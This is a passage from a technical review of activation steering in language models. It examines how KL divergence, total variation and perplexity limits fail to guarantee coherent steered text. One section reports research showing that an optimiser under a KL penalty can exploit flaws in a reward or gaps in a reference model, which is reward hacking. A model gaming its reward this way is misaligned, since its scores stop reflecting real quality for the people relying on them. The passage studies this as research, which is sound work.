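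*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) puts the penalty into the search for the steering vectors themselves. It looks for vectors that maximise

expected reward − λ KL(steered‖unsteered)

over the whole reply. The gradient of this KL term is awkward to estimate, because changing the vectors also changes which texts the steered model writes, and those texts are the contexts over which the formula averages. Random sampling gives a noisy estimate, so the method uses an easier approximation. Either way, λ only sets a price. A large enough reward can justify any finite divergence, so a penalty alone guarantees no maximum.

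### Training the model to tolerate steering

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) retrained Llama 2 7B Chat rather than changing the steering. Their method, KL-then-steer, trains the model on batches of benign prompts. For each steered batch, they drew a steering vector and a strength at random and updated the model's weights to reduce KL(steered‖unsteered), with the original model as the unsteered reference. They left other batches unsteered so that the model would also keep its normal behaviour without steering. After training, they steered the model in the usual way.

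In principle, this training should remove the wanted effects of steering along with the side effects. Stickland and colleagues found that it mostly didn't, which they attribute to the difference between the benign prompts used in training and the adversarial prompts on which they wanted steering to work. If they are right, the method suits a vector that should act only on unusual inputs. It would be a poor choice for making ordinary answers more cheerful, because the training penalises that change.

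The main test used a harmlessness vector with negative multipliers, which made the model more cautious. MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with answers scored by GPT-4, measured how helpful the model remained.

| Multiplier | MT-Bench, original model | MT-Bench, after KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 |

The comparison at −0.75 is the fairest, because steering had the same effect on both models. Each gave a harmful reply to 17.6 per cent of the adversarial prompts, down from about 20 per cent without steering. The retrained model scored half a point higher than the original, which had lost nearly two points from steering, so most of the damage remained. At −0.5, the retrained model gave fewer harmful replies and scored higher.

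The paper's headline result, a 44 per cent fall in successful attacks with almost no loss of helpfulness, comes from combining KL-then-steer with a second fine-tuning method, direct preference optimization. In the main results table, however, the attack success rate is 13.5 per cent for that combination with steering and 20.3 per cent for the original model, a fall of about a third.

The sycophancy result is better evidence that the training generalises, because the training vectors came from concepts such as crime and anger. When Stickland and colleagues added a vector against sycophancy to the same retrained model, its preference for answers the user had suggested fell by 45 per cent, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose. They still describe a trade-off between changing behaviour and preserving performance, and recommend steering as an addition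 to fine-tuning.

### Capping the strength and filtering candidates

A researcher with a fixed steering vector can use KL divergence to choose its strength. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) steered reasoning models towards shorter working, using a vector from 50 pairs of verbose and concise solutions. They derived in three steps the largest strength α that keeps KL(unsteered‖steered) below a limit ε.

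First, they split the change in the logits into two parts. One grows in proportion to α, at a rate a. The other comes from the curvature of the later layers and is at most ½Lα², where L bounds how fast the rate itself can change. Next, they showed that KL is never more than a quarter of the squared length of the logit change. Together these give

KL(unsteered‖steered) ≤ ¼ (aα + ½Lα²)²

Finally, they solved for α, dropping the smallest term and adding a correction factor to compensate. When curvature is negligible, α = 2√ε / a.

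They set ε to 0.001 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, steering can then move at most 2.2 per cent of the probability at any token position. The limit is strict even when the divergence is measured in the direction that penalizes nonsense tokens less, since a token with almost no unsteered probability could rise only to about 0.001.

In practice, the limit is less strict than the derivation implies. The formula gives a sensible steering strength for a typical token but doesn't guarantee that every token stays within the limit. Azizi and colleagues estimated a as the median over 50 calibration states, so about half of those states have a higher value than the formula assumes. A state with twice the median value could have up to four times the intended divergence. For L, they used the 95th percentile, which is more cautious.

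It still worked well on mathematics. On the MATH500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's average working shrank from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, and accuracy went from 88.8 to 89.0 per cent. A tiny shift per token can have such a large effect because it acts on thousands of tokens in a row. When Azizi and colleagues tried a range of strengths on that model and dataset, accuracy began to drop at about the strength their formula chose. That one match is encouraging, but the best limit could well differ for another task.

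*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers language-model agents, measures the divergence directly at each of a fixed set of steering strengths and keeps the largest strength for which KL(unsteered‖steered) is within a threshold. This avoids any assumption about typical tokens but requires extra computation for every strength tried.

Both methods count the intended change as divergence. A vector that makes joyful words more likely has to shift probability toward them, so a strict filter may reject it for having its intended effect. When comparing steering directions, *FishBack* (2026) avoids this by removing the words that express the concept, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and computing KL(unsteered‖steered) on those alone. In the earlier weather example at α = 2, the full KL is 1.45 nats, and it falls to 0.47 when "lovely" and "glorious" are removed. The remaining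 divergence comes from "cold" becoming less likely relative to "mild". If two vectors raise the probability of joyful words equally, the one with the smaller remaining KL changes the relative probabilities of the other words less.

### AntiPaSTO's coherence barrier

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses the most elaborate limit, built for steering towards honesty or dishonesty. The method trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters. It decomposes some of the model's weight matrices into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a gain, and learns to rotate the input directions and adjust the gains. The adapter thus changes how layers compute activations, whereas a steering vector adds a constant to them. The steering strength can be −1, 0 or +1.

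The training data are 800 pairs of prompts without replies. The prompts in each pair differ only in one word, "honest" or "dishonest", and the difference between their activations gives a reference direction. The main training objective is for the adapter to shift that difference one way along the direction at strength +1 and the other way at −1. An optimiser can satisfy this objective with very large shifts that ruin the text, so Clark added two constraints. One requires the model's preference between the two kinds of answer to move in opposite directions at +1 and −1. The other is the coherence barrier, which he computes in four steps.

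At each token t, the barrier first measures TV between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions. It then sets a budget from the entropy H of the unsteered distribution:

θ = 0.3 √(H + 0.1)

When the unsteered model is certain of the next token, H is 0 and the budget is about 0.095. When H is 2 nats, roughly the entropy of seven equally likely tokens, the budget is about 0.43. Steering can therefore change a choice among several plausible words much more than the word after "The capital of France is". Training treats H as a constant, so the adapter can't increase the budget by changing H.

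In the third step, the barrier penalises only the excess v = max(0, TV − θ):

φ = −λ log(1 − v / (1 − θ))

Within the budget the penalty is exactly zero, and it plays no part in training. Beyond it, the penalty grows as follows.

| TV at the token | Penalty when H = 0 | Penalty when H = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.12λ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59λ | 0.12λ |
| 0.9 | 2.20λ | 1.73λ |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

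The penalty is zero within the budget, rises gradually beyond it, and becomes infinite only when total variation distance (TV) reaches 1, where the two distributions do not overlap. Clark calls this a hard log barrier, but an adapter can exceed the budget if that improves the main objective enough to outweigh the penalty.

The last step combines the penalties for all N tokens with a LogSumExp function:

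τ log [(1/N) Σ exp(φ / τ)]

One ruined token among many good ones barely changes a plain average. If 99 tokens have no penalty and one has a penalty of 2.2, the average is 0.022. LogSumExp with τ = 0.1 gives 1.74, much closer to the worst token's penalty. A larger τ brings the result closer to the average.

Clark tested the parts by removing them one at a time on Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. He used DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas, plus control questions about arithmetic and favourite colours that honesty steering should not affect. His measure, Steering F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with weights for how confident the unsteered model was and a factor for the probability on the permitted answers. Both precision and recall use a net figure, which is the honesty answers that flip in the intended direction minus those that flip the wrong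 way. Recall is this figure divided by the number of honesty questions, and precision is the figure divided by the sum of the figure and the flips on control questions.

Over three training runs with different random seeds, the full method averaged 21.4 on Steering F1 (standard deviation 5.5). Without the coherence barrier, it averaged 5.2 (standard deviation 3.8). The gap is about three times the larger standard deviation, so the barrier very probably helps, even with so few runs. The full method's actual score is less certain, because the paper's main results list it as 31.2 on the same model. Steering F1 counts yes-or-no answers, so the ablation doesn't measure how well the model writes a paragraph.

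The barrier also did little to protect unrelated answers. In the main results, steering flipped 29.9 per cent of the honesty answers in the intended direction, but it also flipped 47.0 per cent of the answers to control questions, compared with 13.4 per cent for simple prompting. His blog post about the method gives 2.1 per cent for the steered control answers. The paper's figure is the better one to use, and it also fits the reported F1 score of 31.2 more closely. A rough calculation from the flip rates gives an F1 of about 29 to 32 with 47.0 per cent, and 40 to 43 with 2.1 per cent.

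The budget formula helps explain such a high rate. Suppose the unsteered model answers "yes" with probability 0.74 and "no" with 0.26. The entropy is 0.57 nats and the budget is 0.246, which is just enough to bring "yes" below one half. Any yes-or-no answer less certain than that can flip without penalty.

### Total variation or KL?

Clark says he chose TV because it has a fixed range, is easy to interpret, and grows in proportion to the probability moved. He argues that KL permits "arbitrarily cheap moves on low-probability tokens" that add up to large shifts. In his blog post, he writes that he first tried penalties on likelihood, on likelihood with entropy, and on KL, and found all three inadequate.

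The argument about moves that add little divergence doesn't hold for a single next-token distribution. Moving a tenth of the probability onto one nonsense token gives a KL(unsteered‖steered), the lenient direction, of 0.105 nats and a TV of 0.10. Spreading that probability over many tokens barely changes these values. If a thousand tokens each rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, KL(unsteered‖steered) and TV are both about 0.10, and KL(steered‖unsteered) is 0.37.

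For small shifts between tokens that were already likely, such as from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, KL grows roughly with the square of the shift. A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient therefore does little to prevent many small changes, which might be the problem Clark ran into. A threshold on KL could fix this, and Pinsker's inequality gives one. Keeping KL below 2θ², which equals 0.18(H + 0.1), guarantees that TV stays within Clark's budget θ at every token. The threshold is 0.018 nats at H = 0 and 0.38 at H = 2.

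A limit on KL(steered‖unsteered) would be much stricter on nonsense tokens than the equivalent TV budget. When the unsteered model is nearly certain of the next token, the TV budget lets a one-in-a-million token rise to more than 9 per cent with no penalty, while the KL limit caps it at about 0.3 per cent. There is still a reasonable case for TV, because a wanted word may also start out very unlikely, and TV leaves more room to raise it. This is nearly the reverse of Clark's argument for TV.

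The formal guarantees in Appendix A.2 of the paper assume that TV stays within budget in every training context, which the barrier makes more likely but doesn't ensure. The first guarantee, that no more than θ of the probability moves at a token, restates the definition of TV. The second is that the chance of the steered and unsteered texts ever differing is at most the sum of the budgets over the whole text, which soon grows large.

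The third claim in the appendix is that perplexity rises by a factor of at most exp(2θ), with θ averaged over tokens, but its proof has an error. The proof assumes that if TV is at most ε, no token's log probability changes by more than log[(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)], which is 0.20 nats for ε = 0.1. In the nonsense-token example, TV is 0.1 but the token's log probability changes by 11.5 nats. A limit on KL(unsteered‖steered) would have given the intended kind of guarantee, because this KL is exactly the average rise in negative log probability on text that the unsteered model writes.

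The experiments don't show whether TV works better than KL either. The main ablation compares the TV barrier only with no barrier, so it supports having some limit on divergence but doesn't test KL. Appendix C lists ideas that failed, including simple difference-of-means vectors, several other adapters, and preference losses on the activations, which collapsed the output, but it doesn't include a KL penalty or a KL limit. The entropy-based budget and the LogSumExp step would work equally well with KL, so a direct test would keep both, replace TV with KL at the threshold of 0.18(H + 0.1), and compare the text as well as the yes-or-no answers.

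## Why low divergence does not guarantee coherent text

All the limits in the previous section are based on the assumption that a steered model will write coherently if its next-token probabilities stay close to those of a coherent unsteered model.

This expectation is reasonable and often holds when steering is gentle. But "close" doesn't specify whether the distributions are close at every token or only on average, on which texts, or for how many tokens in a row. The worked examples below use invented probabilities to show how much each of these can matter. Replies are 200 tokens long, roughly 150 words, unless stated otherwise.

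### One bad token in a good average

Suppose steering leaves 199 of the 200 next-token distributions exactly as they were. At the remaining position, halfway through a recipe, it raises the probability of a token that derails the reply, such as the start of a block of computer code, from 0.001 to 0.9. Nine replies in ten now go wrong at that point. KL(steered‖unsteered) there is

0.9 log(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.999) ≈ 5.9 nats

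which is a huge divergence for one token. Averaged over the reply, it is 0.03 nats per token.

A harmless change can also average 0.03 nats. This happens if the unsteered model gives two good words equal probability at every position and steering shifts each choice to 62:38. The average alone can't distinguish slightly different word choice from a reply that usually becomes incoherent. The bad token is even harder to detect with the other measures, which average 0.011 nats for KL(unsteered‖steered) and 0.0045 for TV.

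Reporting the largest divergence alongside the average would reveal large divergences that a low average hides. The LogSumExp step in Clark's coherence barrier serves a similar purpose. A steering strength tuned to the median token, like the one Azizi and colleagues compute, does not guard against these large divergences.

### Small changes over a long reply

A limit on each token's divergence rules out large spikes, but small changes still add up. If TV is at most 0.02 in every context, the random draws of the steered and unsteered models can be arranged so that they pick the same token with at least 98 per cent probability at each step. The guaranteed chance that they write the same 200 tokens is then 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 per cent. A 95 per cent guarantee would need a TV of at most 0.00026 per token. With Clark's smallest budget, 0.095, the guaranteed chance is about two in a billion.

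Different text isn't necessarily worse, since two replies sampled from the unsteered model also differ from each other. The TV limit doesn't restrict which tokens gain the 2 per cent of probability that steering moves. If steering always moves it from "big" to "large", the reply is fine, but if steering always moves it to a token that derails the reply, about 98 per cent of replies derail.

KL gives a better guarantee over long texts than per-token TV does. As *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* sets out, KL(steered‖unsteered) for a whole reply is exactly the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the texts that the steered model writes. If KL is at most 0.001 nats in every context, which is the limit Azizi and colleagues aimed for, the total over 200 tokens is at most 0.2 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, TV between the two models' whole replies is then at most 0.32. Converting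 the same limit to TV at each token and then compounding over 200 tokens gives a bound of 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. The TV bound derived from whole-reply KL grows with the square root of the length, so it stays useful for longer texts.

The divergence limit guarantees little over long outputs. Azizi and colleagues' shortened solutions averaged 1,543 tokens, and at that length the bound on total variation (TV) is 0.88. Their model kept its accuracy, but the limit couldn't have guaranteed that, so the result must also have depended on where their steering vector moved the probability.

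### The contexts that steering creates

These calculations assume that the limit holds in every context, but researchers measure divergence on a chosen set of texts, such as prompts or replies from the unsteered model. The steered model soon writes text outside that set.

Suppose that, on ordinary reference text, steering adds a 1 per cent chance at each token of an odd word that the unsteered model would almost never use. KL(unsteered‖steered) is then about 0.01 nats per token. In 200-token steered replies, 87 per cent of the replies contain an odd word, and about 57 per cent of all token positions come after one. The reference text has no such positions, so the measured divergence would be 0.01 whether the model recovered from the odd word or diverged by 2 nats at every later token.

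*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* states that its practical penalty uses contexts written by the unsteered model. The penalty also approximates the KL at each token as half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the unsteered probabilities. The paper proves that the gradient of this penalty closely matches that of the exact KL when the steering vectors are small, but notes that this result doesn't guarantee accuracy for large ones.

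The derailing token shows how large the error can get. Raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.9 by changing only its own logit takes an increase of about 9.1. Because the token had almost no unsteered probability, half the weighted variance is only 0.04 nats, while the true KL is 5.9 nats, so the penalty would reflect less than 1 per cent of the actual divergence. This is an extreme case, and in the paper's experiments coherence scores stayed comparable to those of Best-of-N, which generates several unsteered replies and keeps the one with the highest reward.

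Clark's training data contain prompts but no replies, so his barrier never measures divergence on text the steered model writes. He acknowledges that his guarantee for whole texts covers only the kinds of context that appear in training. He also thinks the guarantee is too pessimistic, citing earlier evidence that language models tend to recover when something disturbs the text they are continuing. That evidence may not fully apply to steering, which disturbs the model at every token.

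Morise (2026) provides a little direct evidence from a steered model in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. Morise fed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a prepared text and steered it at a single token. The next token was either the one in the prepared text or the one the steered model had chosen, and the model's internal features at the following step were very similar in both cases. Changing one token therefore seems to do little on its own. However, the measurement averaged over four tokens, which dilutes the effect of changing one, and it covered only the next step, so it can't show what happens after a hundred steered tokens.

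Measuring on the steered replies themselves avoids the mismatch. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computes the average negative log probability that the unsteered model gives to each token of a steered reply, and compares it with the same figure for the unsteered model's own reply. This covers the right contexts, but averaging over tokens can hide a single bad token or a change in length. The study's separate token count shows that, when steering towards compassion, one of its three methods lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths.

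### Faults that the unsteered model shares

The unsteered model writes coherently in its usual contexts, but if the preceding text is already incoherent, it may well continue in the same way.

Suppose a reply has fallen into a loop. The unsteered model gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.98, and the steered model gives it 0.99. KL(steered‖unsteered) is about 0.003 nats, one of the lowest values in this section, although the text is useless. The small difference also compounds, so the chance that the loop continues for another 200 tokens is 1.8 per cent at 0.98 and 13 per cent at 0.99.

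Long loops even lower the average divergence per token, so a worse reply can score better. If entering the loop adds 5.9 nats, as the derailing token did, and each later token adds 0.003, a 200-token reply averages 0.033 nats per token. A 1,000-token reply that loops almost from start to finish averages 0.009, less than a third as much.

Some researchers add separate checks for this or a similar reason. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) searches for a steering strength for each input and penalises KL(unsteered‖steered) during the search. It also rejects an output, whatever its KL, if the ending exactly repeats the passage just before it, or if the output reaches the maximum length while the model still gives almost no probability to stopping.

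The problem is broader than loops. A language model learns to predict human writing, but its predictions are uncertain in unfamiliar contexts, so it gives some probability to things no person would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a steered model can be close to the unsteered model, and the unsteered model close to human writing, while the steered model is still far from human writing. For example, the steered and unsteered models might be identical and give a probability of 0.005 to a nonsense token that a human writer never uses. The unsteered model is then within about 0.005 nats of the human writer, yet KL(steered‖human) is infinite because the steered model sometimes writes that token. If replies were 200 tokens long, 63 per cent of them would contain it.

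### What an optimiser does with the remaining freedom

A difference-of-means vector comes from simple averaging, so any damage it does is accidental. Other methods search for the vector, adapter or strength that scores highest. Such a search tends to find whatever raises the score without adding much divergence, including ways to exploit flaws in the score and gaps in the unsteered model's knowledge.

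Cohen and colleagues study an idealised predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on those with shorter programs. For any explanation of how people behave, there is another that agrees with it completely until some new kind of event happens, then switches to a different behaviour. Both fit the data so far equally well, so if the switch takes only 20 extra bits to describe, the second explanation keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the weight of the first. An optimiser that adopts the switched behaviour after the event incurs at most 20 bits of KL divergence (about 14 nats) in total, however long it runs. Spread over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0014 nats per token.

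The theorem concerns behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward, but the same reasoning applies to any behaviour with a short description, which would include repeating one word. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. No one can run the idealised predictor, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. When they fine-tuned a language model with Mixtral-8x7B as the reference, they found that it exploited the probability the reference model still assigned to simple behaviours. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

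*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines flaws in the score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training raises a learned reward while a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error in the reward.

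The main result assumes that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Extreme errors are then rare, but not vanishingly rare. An optimiser can leave nearly all replies unchanged and make a tiny share of them score extremely high.

The table shows the arithmetic for two invented score distributions. In each row, the optimiser raises the share of replies scoring above a threshold just enough to add at least 10 points to the average score. Without steering, the chance of a score above t is t⁻³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

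| Threshold t | Share of replies raised above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the KL required for the same gain in average score approaches zero as the optimiser concentrates that gain in fewer replies, whereas with a light tail it stays at about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed error, the average reward can rise without limit under any positive KL limit, however small, while the average true value ends up no better than at the start. They conclude that this happens "even with zero KL divergence", which slightly overstates the theorem, since two models with a KL of exactly zero behave identically.

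For steering, this is more a problem with the score than with the text. In the last row of the table, 999,999 replies in a million are as coherent as before. A researcher who saw a low KL and a much higher average score would conclude that steering had worked, when it had done little except make a few replies absurd.

Several things limit how far the theorem applies. A judge's score from 0 to 2 has a maximum, so it can't have a heavy tail. A steering vector also can't produce every possible distribution of replies, so it may not be able to produce the low-KL solution in the proof. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but using even the best one in 1 per cent of replies would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

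But light tails alone don't make the score safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that light tails lead to good outcomes if the error is also independent of the true value, which they doubt is the case in practice. In one of their examples, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for very good and very bad replies, but for replies within one standard deviation of the average it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores go almost entirely to middling replies with large positive errors, so selecting harder on the score can't push the true value beyond one standard deviation above average. (The paper gives the limit as the average itself, but the calculation gives one standard deviation above it.) A steering researcher who picks the strength with the best concept score faces a similar risk if the judge overrates incoherent text full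 of concept words, as it did in Castillo and colleagues' Pythia results.

### A limit on whole replies, and its price

A defender of the safeguard can answer most of these problems by limiting divergence over whole replies. A limit on TV applies to the probability of any event, and "the reply is incoherent" is an event. Therefore

P_steered(incoherent) ≤ P_unsteered(incoherent) + TV

where TV now compares the distributions of complete replies to a prompt. If 2 per cent of unsteered replies are incoherent and TV is 0.05, at most 7 per cent of steered replies are. This holds for any definition of incoherence, and it covers spikes, accumulated changes, loops and the contexts that steering creates. An optimiser can't get round it either.

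The TV bound also limits the intended effect of steering, because "the reply is cheerful" is an event too. If 30 per cent of unsteered replies are cheerful, a TV of 0.05 allows at most 35 per cent after steering. Reaching 80 per cent needs a TV of at least 0.5, and the bound then allows up to 52 per cent of replies to be incoherent. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a TV of at most 0.05 only if the total KL is no more than 0.005 nats. Over 200 tokens, that averages 0.000025 nats per token, one-fortieth of Azizi and colleagues' limit.

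Published results show the same symmetry. When Castillo and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B at factor 1, its average concept score rose by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 2. An average on that scale can't change by more than twice the total variation distance (TV), so TV over whole replies was at least 0.16. A TV of 0.16 would also allow quality, scored on the same scale, to fall by up to 0.32, and it fell by 0.30.

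KL gives a better limit, because raising the rate of a rare property takes more KL than raising the rate of a common one by the same amount. The KL between two models' rates for any yes-or-no property can't exceed the KL between their whole replies. The table gives the highest rate each property could reach under this bound if all the allowed KL(steered‖unsteered) went toward raising that rate.

| Total KL (nats) | Wanted behaviour, 30% unsteered | Incoherent replies, 2% unsteered | Incoherent replies, 0.1% unsteered |
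|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 35% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 27% | 13% |

Under a divergence limit of 0.5 nats, steering could raise the wanted behaviour from 30 to 78 per cent, while incoherence could rise from 0.1 per cent to 13 per cent at worst. This guarantee is useful if the unsteered model almost never breaks down and already shows the wanted behaviour fairly often. It is much less useful if the unsteered model hardly ever shows the behaviour, because the limit then restricts the behaviour as tightly as it restricts incoherence.

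Unlike a KL limit, a TV limit does not favor common outcomes. Cohen and colleagues argue that it does much worse than KL even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted writer. A TV limit of 0.05 allows one reply in 20 to be anything, including text the reference would never produce.

The KL guarantee also depends on knowing the total divergence. To measure it, a researcher has to sample complete replies from the steered model and add up the divergence along each one. If one reply in a thousand contains a very large divergence, a test on 100 replies will probably miss it.

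### High divergence in fluent text

Divergence limits can also reject good text. Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer English questions in French, and steering raises the probability of a French first word from 0.0001 to 0.99. KL(steered‖unsteered) at that word is about 9.1 nats. After a French first word, the unsteered model would continue in French too, so assume the later tokens add no divergence. The average over 200 tokens is then 0.045 nats, 1.5 times the average for the derailed recipe. A filter with a threshold of 0.04 nats would reject the fluent French and keep the recipe that turns into computer code.

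In an informal forum comment, one researcher describes a similar difficulty with real steering vectors. The project had found hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produced the same kind of behaviour. Plots of KL divergence seemed to show where vectors that made the model write code stopped producing meaningful results, but they didn't show this for vectors that led to text about aliens or to science and mathematics problems. The researcher wondered whether the difference depended on how far each kind of text was from ordinary English, which would fit the French example, but wasn't convinced. The project had also measured KL only at the last token position, so the plots may have missed what happened later in the text. The comment is weak evidence about KL in general, but it shows that one position is a poor basis for judging a whole reply.

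Morise reports another case in which a stricter limit didn't reliably protect the text. The task was to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ask a chosen type of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives. Morise built each steering vector from sparse-autoencoder features, with a budget of 10 or 30 meant to limit unnatural text. The expected trade-off between better fluency at smaller budgets and stronger steering at larger ones was "not always monotonic".

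This budget limits an estimate of how much the activity rates of internal features differ from their rates on a reference set of texts. The estimate uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. In this experiment, the reference set consisted of generated questions of all seven types, not general prose. Because the budget doesn't limit next-token divergence, the result provides little evidence about the KL and TV limits discussed so far.

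Morise gives two reasons for the irregular results. First, the method checks the budget each time it considers adding one feature but never applies it to the finished vector. The researcher then multiplies that vector by a separately chosen steering strength, so a vector built under the strict budget can still steer the model more strongly than one built under the loose budget. Second, the fluency score also included whether the reply was a single short question without a preface, so a readable reply could lose marks for its format.

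## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter needs only a finished reply and a language model to score it. The researcher measures how predictable the reply is to the scoring model, then discards replies that are too unpredictable or rejects steering strengths that produce many of them. Perplexity is

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier text)]

where N is the number of tokens in the reply and p is the scoring model's probability for each one.

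Suppose the scoring model gives the four tokens of "The weather is lovely" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their negative logs are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.2. The text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 3.2 equally likely tokens. If the last word were "carburettor" instead, with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would rise to 17.8.

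### Which model does the scoring

Scoring a reply with the steered model largely defeats the purpose of the filter. In the recipe example from the previous section, steering raised the probability of a derailing token from 0.001 to 0.9. That token adds 0.1 nats to the sum if the steered model scores the text, but 6.9 nats if the unsteered model does.

The unsteered model is therefore a better choice for computing perplexity, though it also assigns low perplexity to a loop once the loop has started. It can also penalise good text for the change steering was meant to make, since a cheerful word is unlikely in a gloomy context even when it fits.

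A third option is to score the text with an unrelated model. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) scored all their texts with OLMo2-13B because they didn't know how each method had altered the generating model's probabilities. Steering doesn't affect an external model, but like other neural language models, it gives repetitive text low perplexity. It may also give high perplexity to good text in a dialect or specialism that was rare in its training data. Perplexities from two scoring models aren't directly comparable, because the models may divide the same text into different tokens.

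An n-gram model is a much simpler scorer that predicts each token from the few before it, using counts from a fixed collection of text. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses one because a neural scorer prone to repetition would rate repetitive text too favourably. Because an n-gram model uses only those few tokens, repeating a phrase earlier in the reply makes it neither more nor less probable. A loop made of an ordinary phrase therefore scores about as well as the phrase does once. The model also can't detect a contradiction or a reply to the wrong question.

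### How perplexity differs from divergence

A divergence compares two whole next-token distributions, whereas perplexity uses only the probability of the chosen token at each position. Researchers can therefore compute perplexity for text from any source, even without access to the steered model. Perplexity also varies by chance, so two replies sampled from the unsteered model have different perplexities even though the divergence is zero.

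The two measures are related when the unsteered model does the scoring. At any position, the expected negative log probability of a token sampled from the steered model is

H(steered) + KL(steered‖unsteered)

where H is entropy. Steering can raise the KL divergence and still lower perplexity if it concentrates the steered distribution enough. In the weather example, steering away from joy at α = −2 lowered entropy from 0.93 to 0.25 nats and raised KL from 0 to 0.31. The sum therefore fell from 0.93 to 0.56, and the perplexity of the next word fell from 2.5 to about 1.8. A perplexity filter would register this shift as an improvement.

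### The effectiveness-fluency study

Researchers often report perplexity as their only check on the fluency of steered text. Macocco and colleagues tested how well perplexity measures fluency, using eight models. They took Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

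The aim was to make each model write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or chemistry, while responding to generic prompts like "Tell a story". Macocco and colleagues compared five methods:

- prompting, with an added sentence such as "You are an expert of X";
- fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 400 sentences about the concept;
- CAA, the difference-of-means recipe;
- ITI (inference-time intervention), which adds vectors taken from linear classifiers;
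- Linear AcT, which fits a linear map that moves the activations towards those of texts about the concept.

Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored the continuations on three scales adapted from AxBench.

The researchers scored about 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and measured their agreement with the judge using linear kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights a two-point disagreement twice as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Kappa was 0.78 for concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following. On fluency, the judge and the human gave the same score about 85 per cent of the time, twice the rate in Castillo and colleagues' check. On instruction following, the judge again scored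 too high. It gave a 2 where the human gave a 1 in 176 cases, mostly for replies that restated the request, such as one that answered "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief".

When steering brought the concept into the base models' text, it also made the text much less fluent, partly through repetition. Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced concept and fluency, but prompting and fine-tuning did better on both. Steering barely affected the instruction-tuned models, whose text stayed fluent and mostly left out the concept. In a separate test of reducing toxic language, however, all three steering methods beat prompting and fine-tuning.

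Macocco and colleagues then checked whether measures that take less compute could replace the judge. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the cases in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and 0 when neither tends to rise or fall with the other. A useful perplexity score should have a strongly negative correlation with fluency, but the correlation was 0.

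Five of the texts they scored show how this can happen.

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A fact about London's population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The loop has the best score and a well-formed question has the worst. The question scores badly because it is short, which gives the scoring model little context for predicting each word, and because carrots don't usually make sounds. An upper limit of 20 would reject the question and keep the loop.

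Fine-tuning produced a similar error on a larger scale. The training sentences were rather literary, and the models learned the style. When asked to describe a sound, a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on socks wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". The sentence is fluent, but few of its words are easy to predict, so text like this raises a method's average perplexity even when the method works well.

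### Type-token ratio

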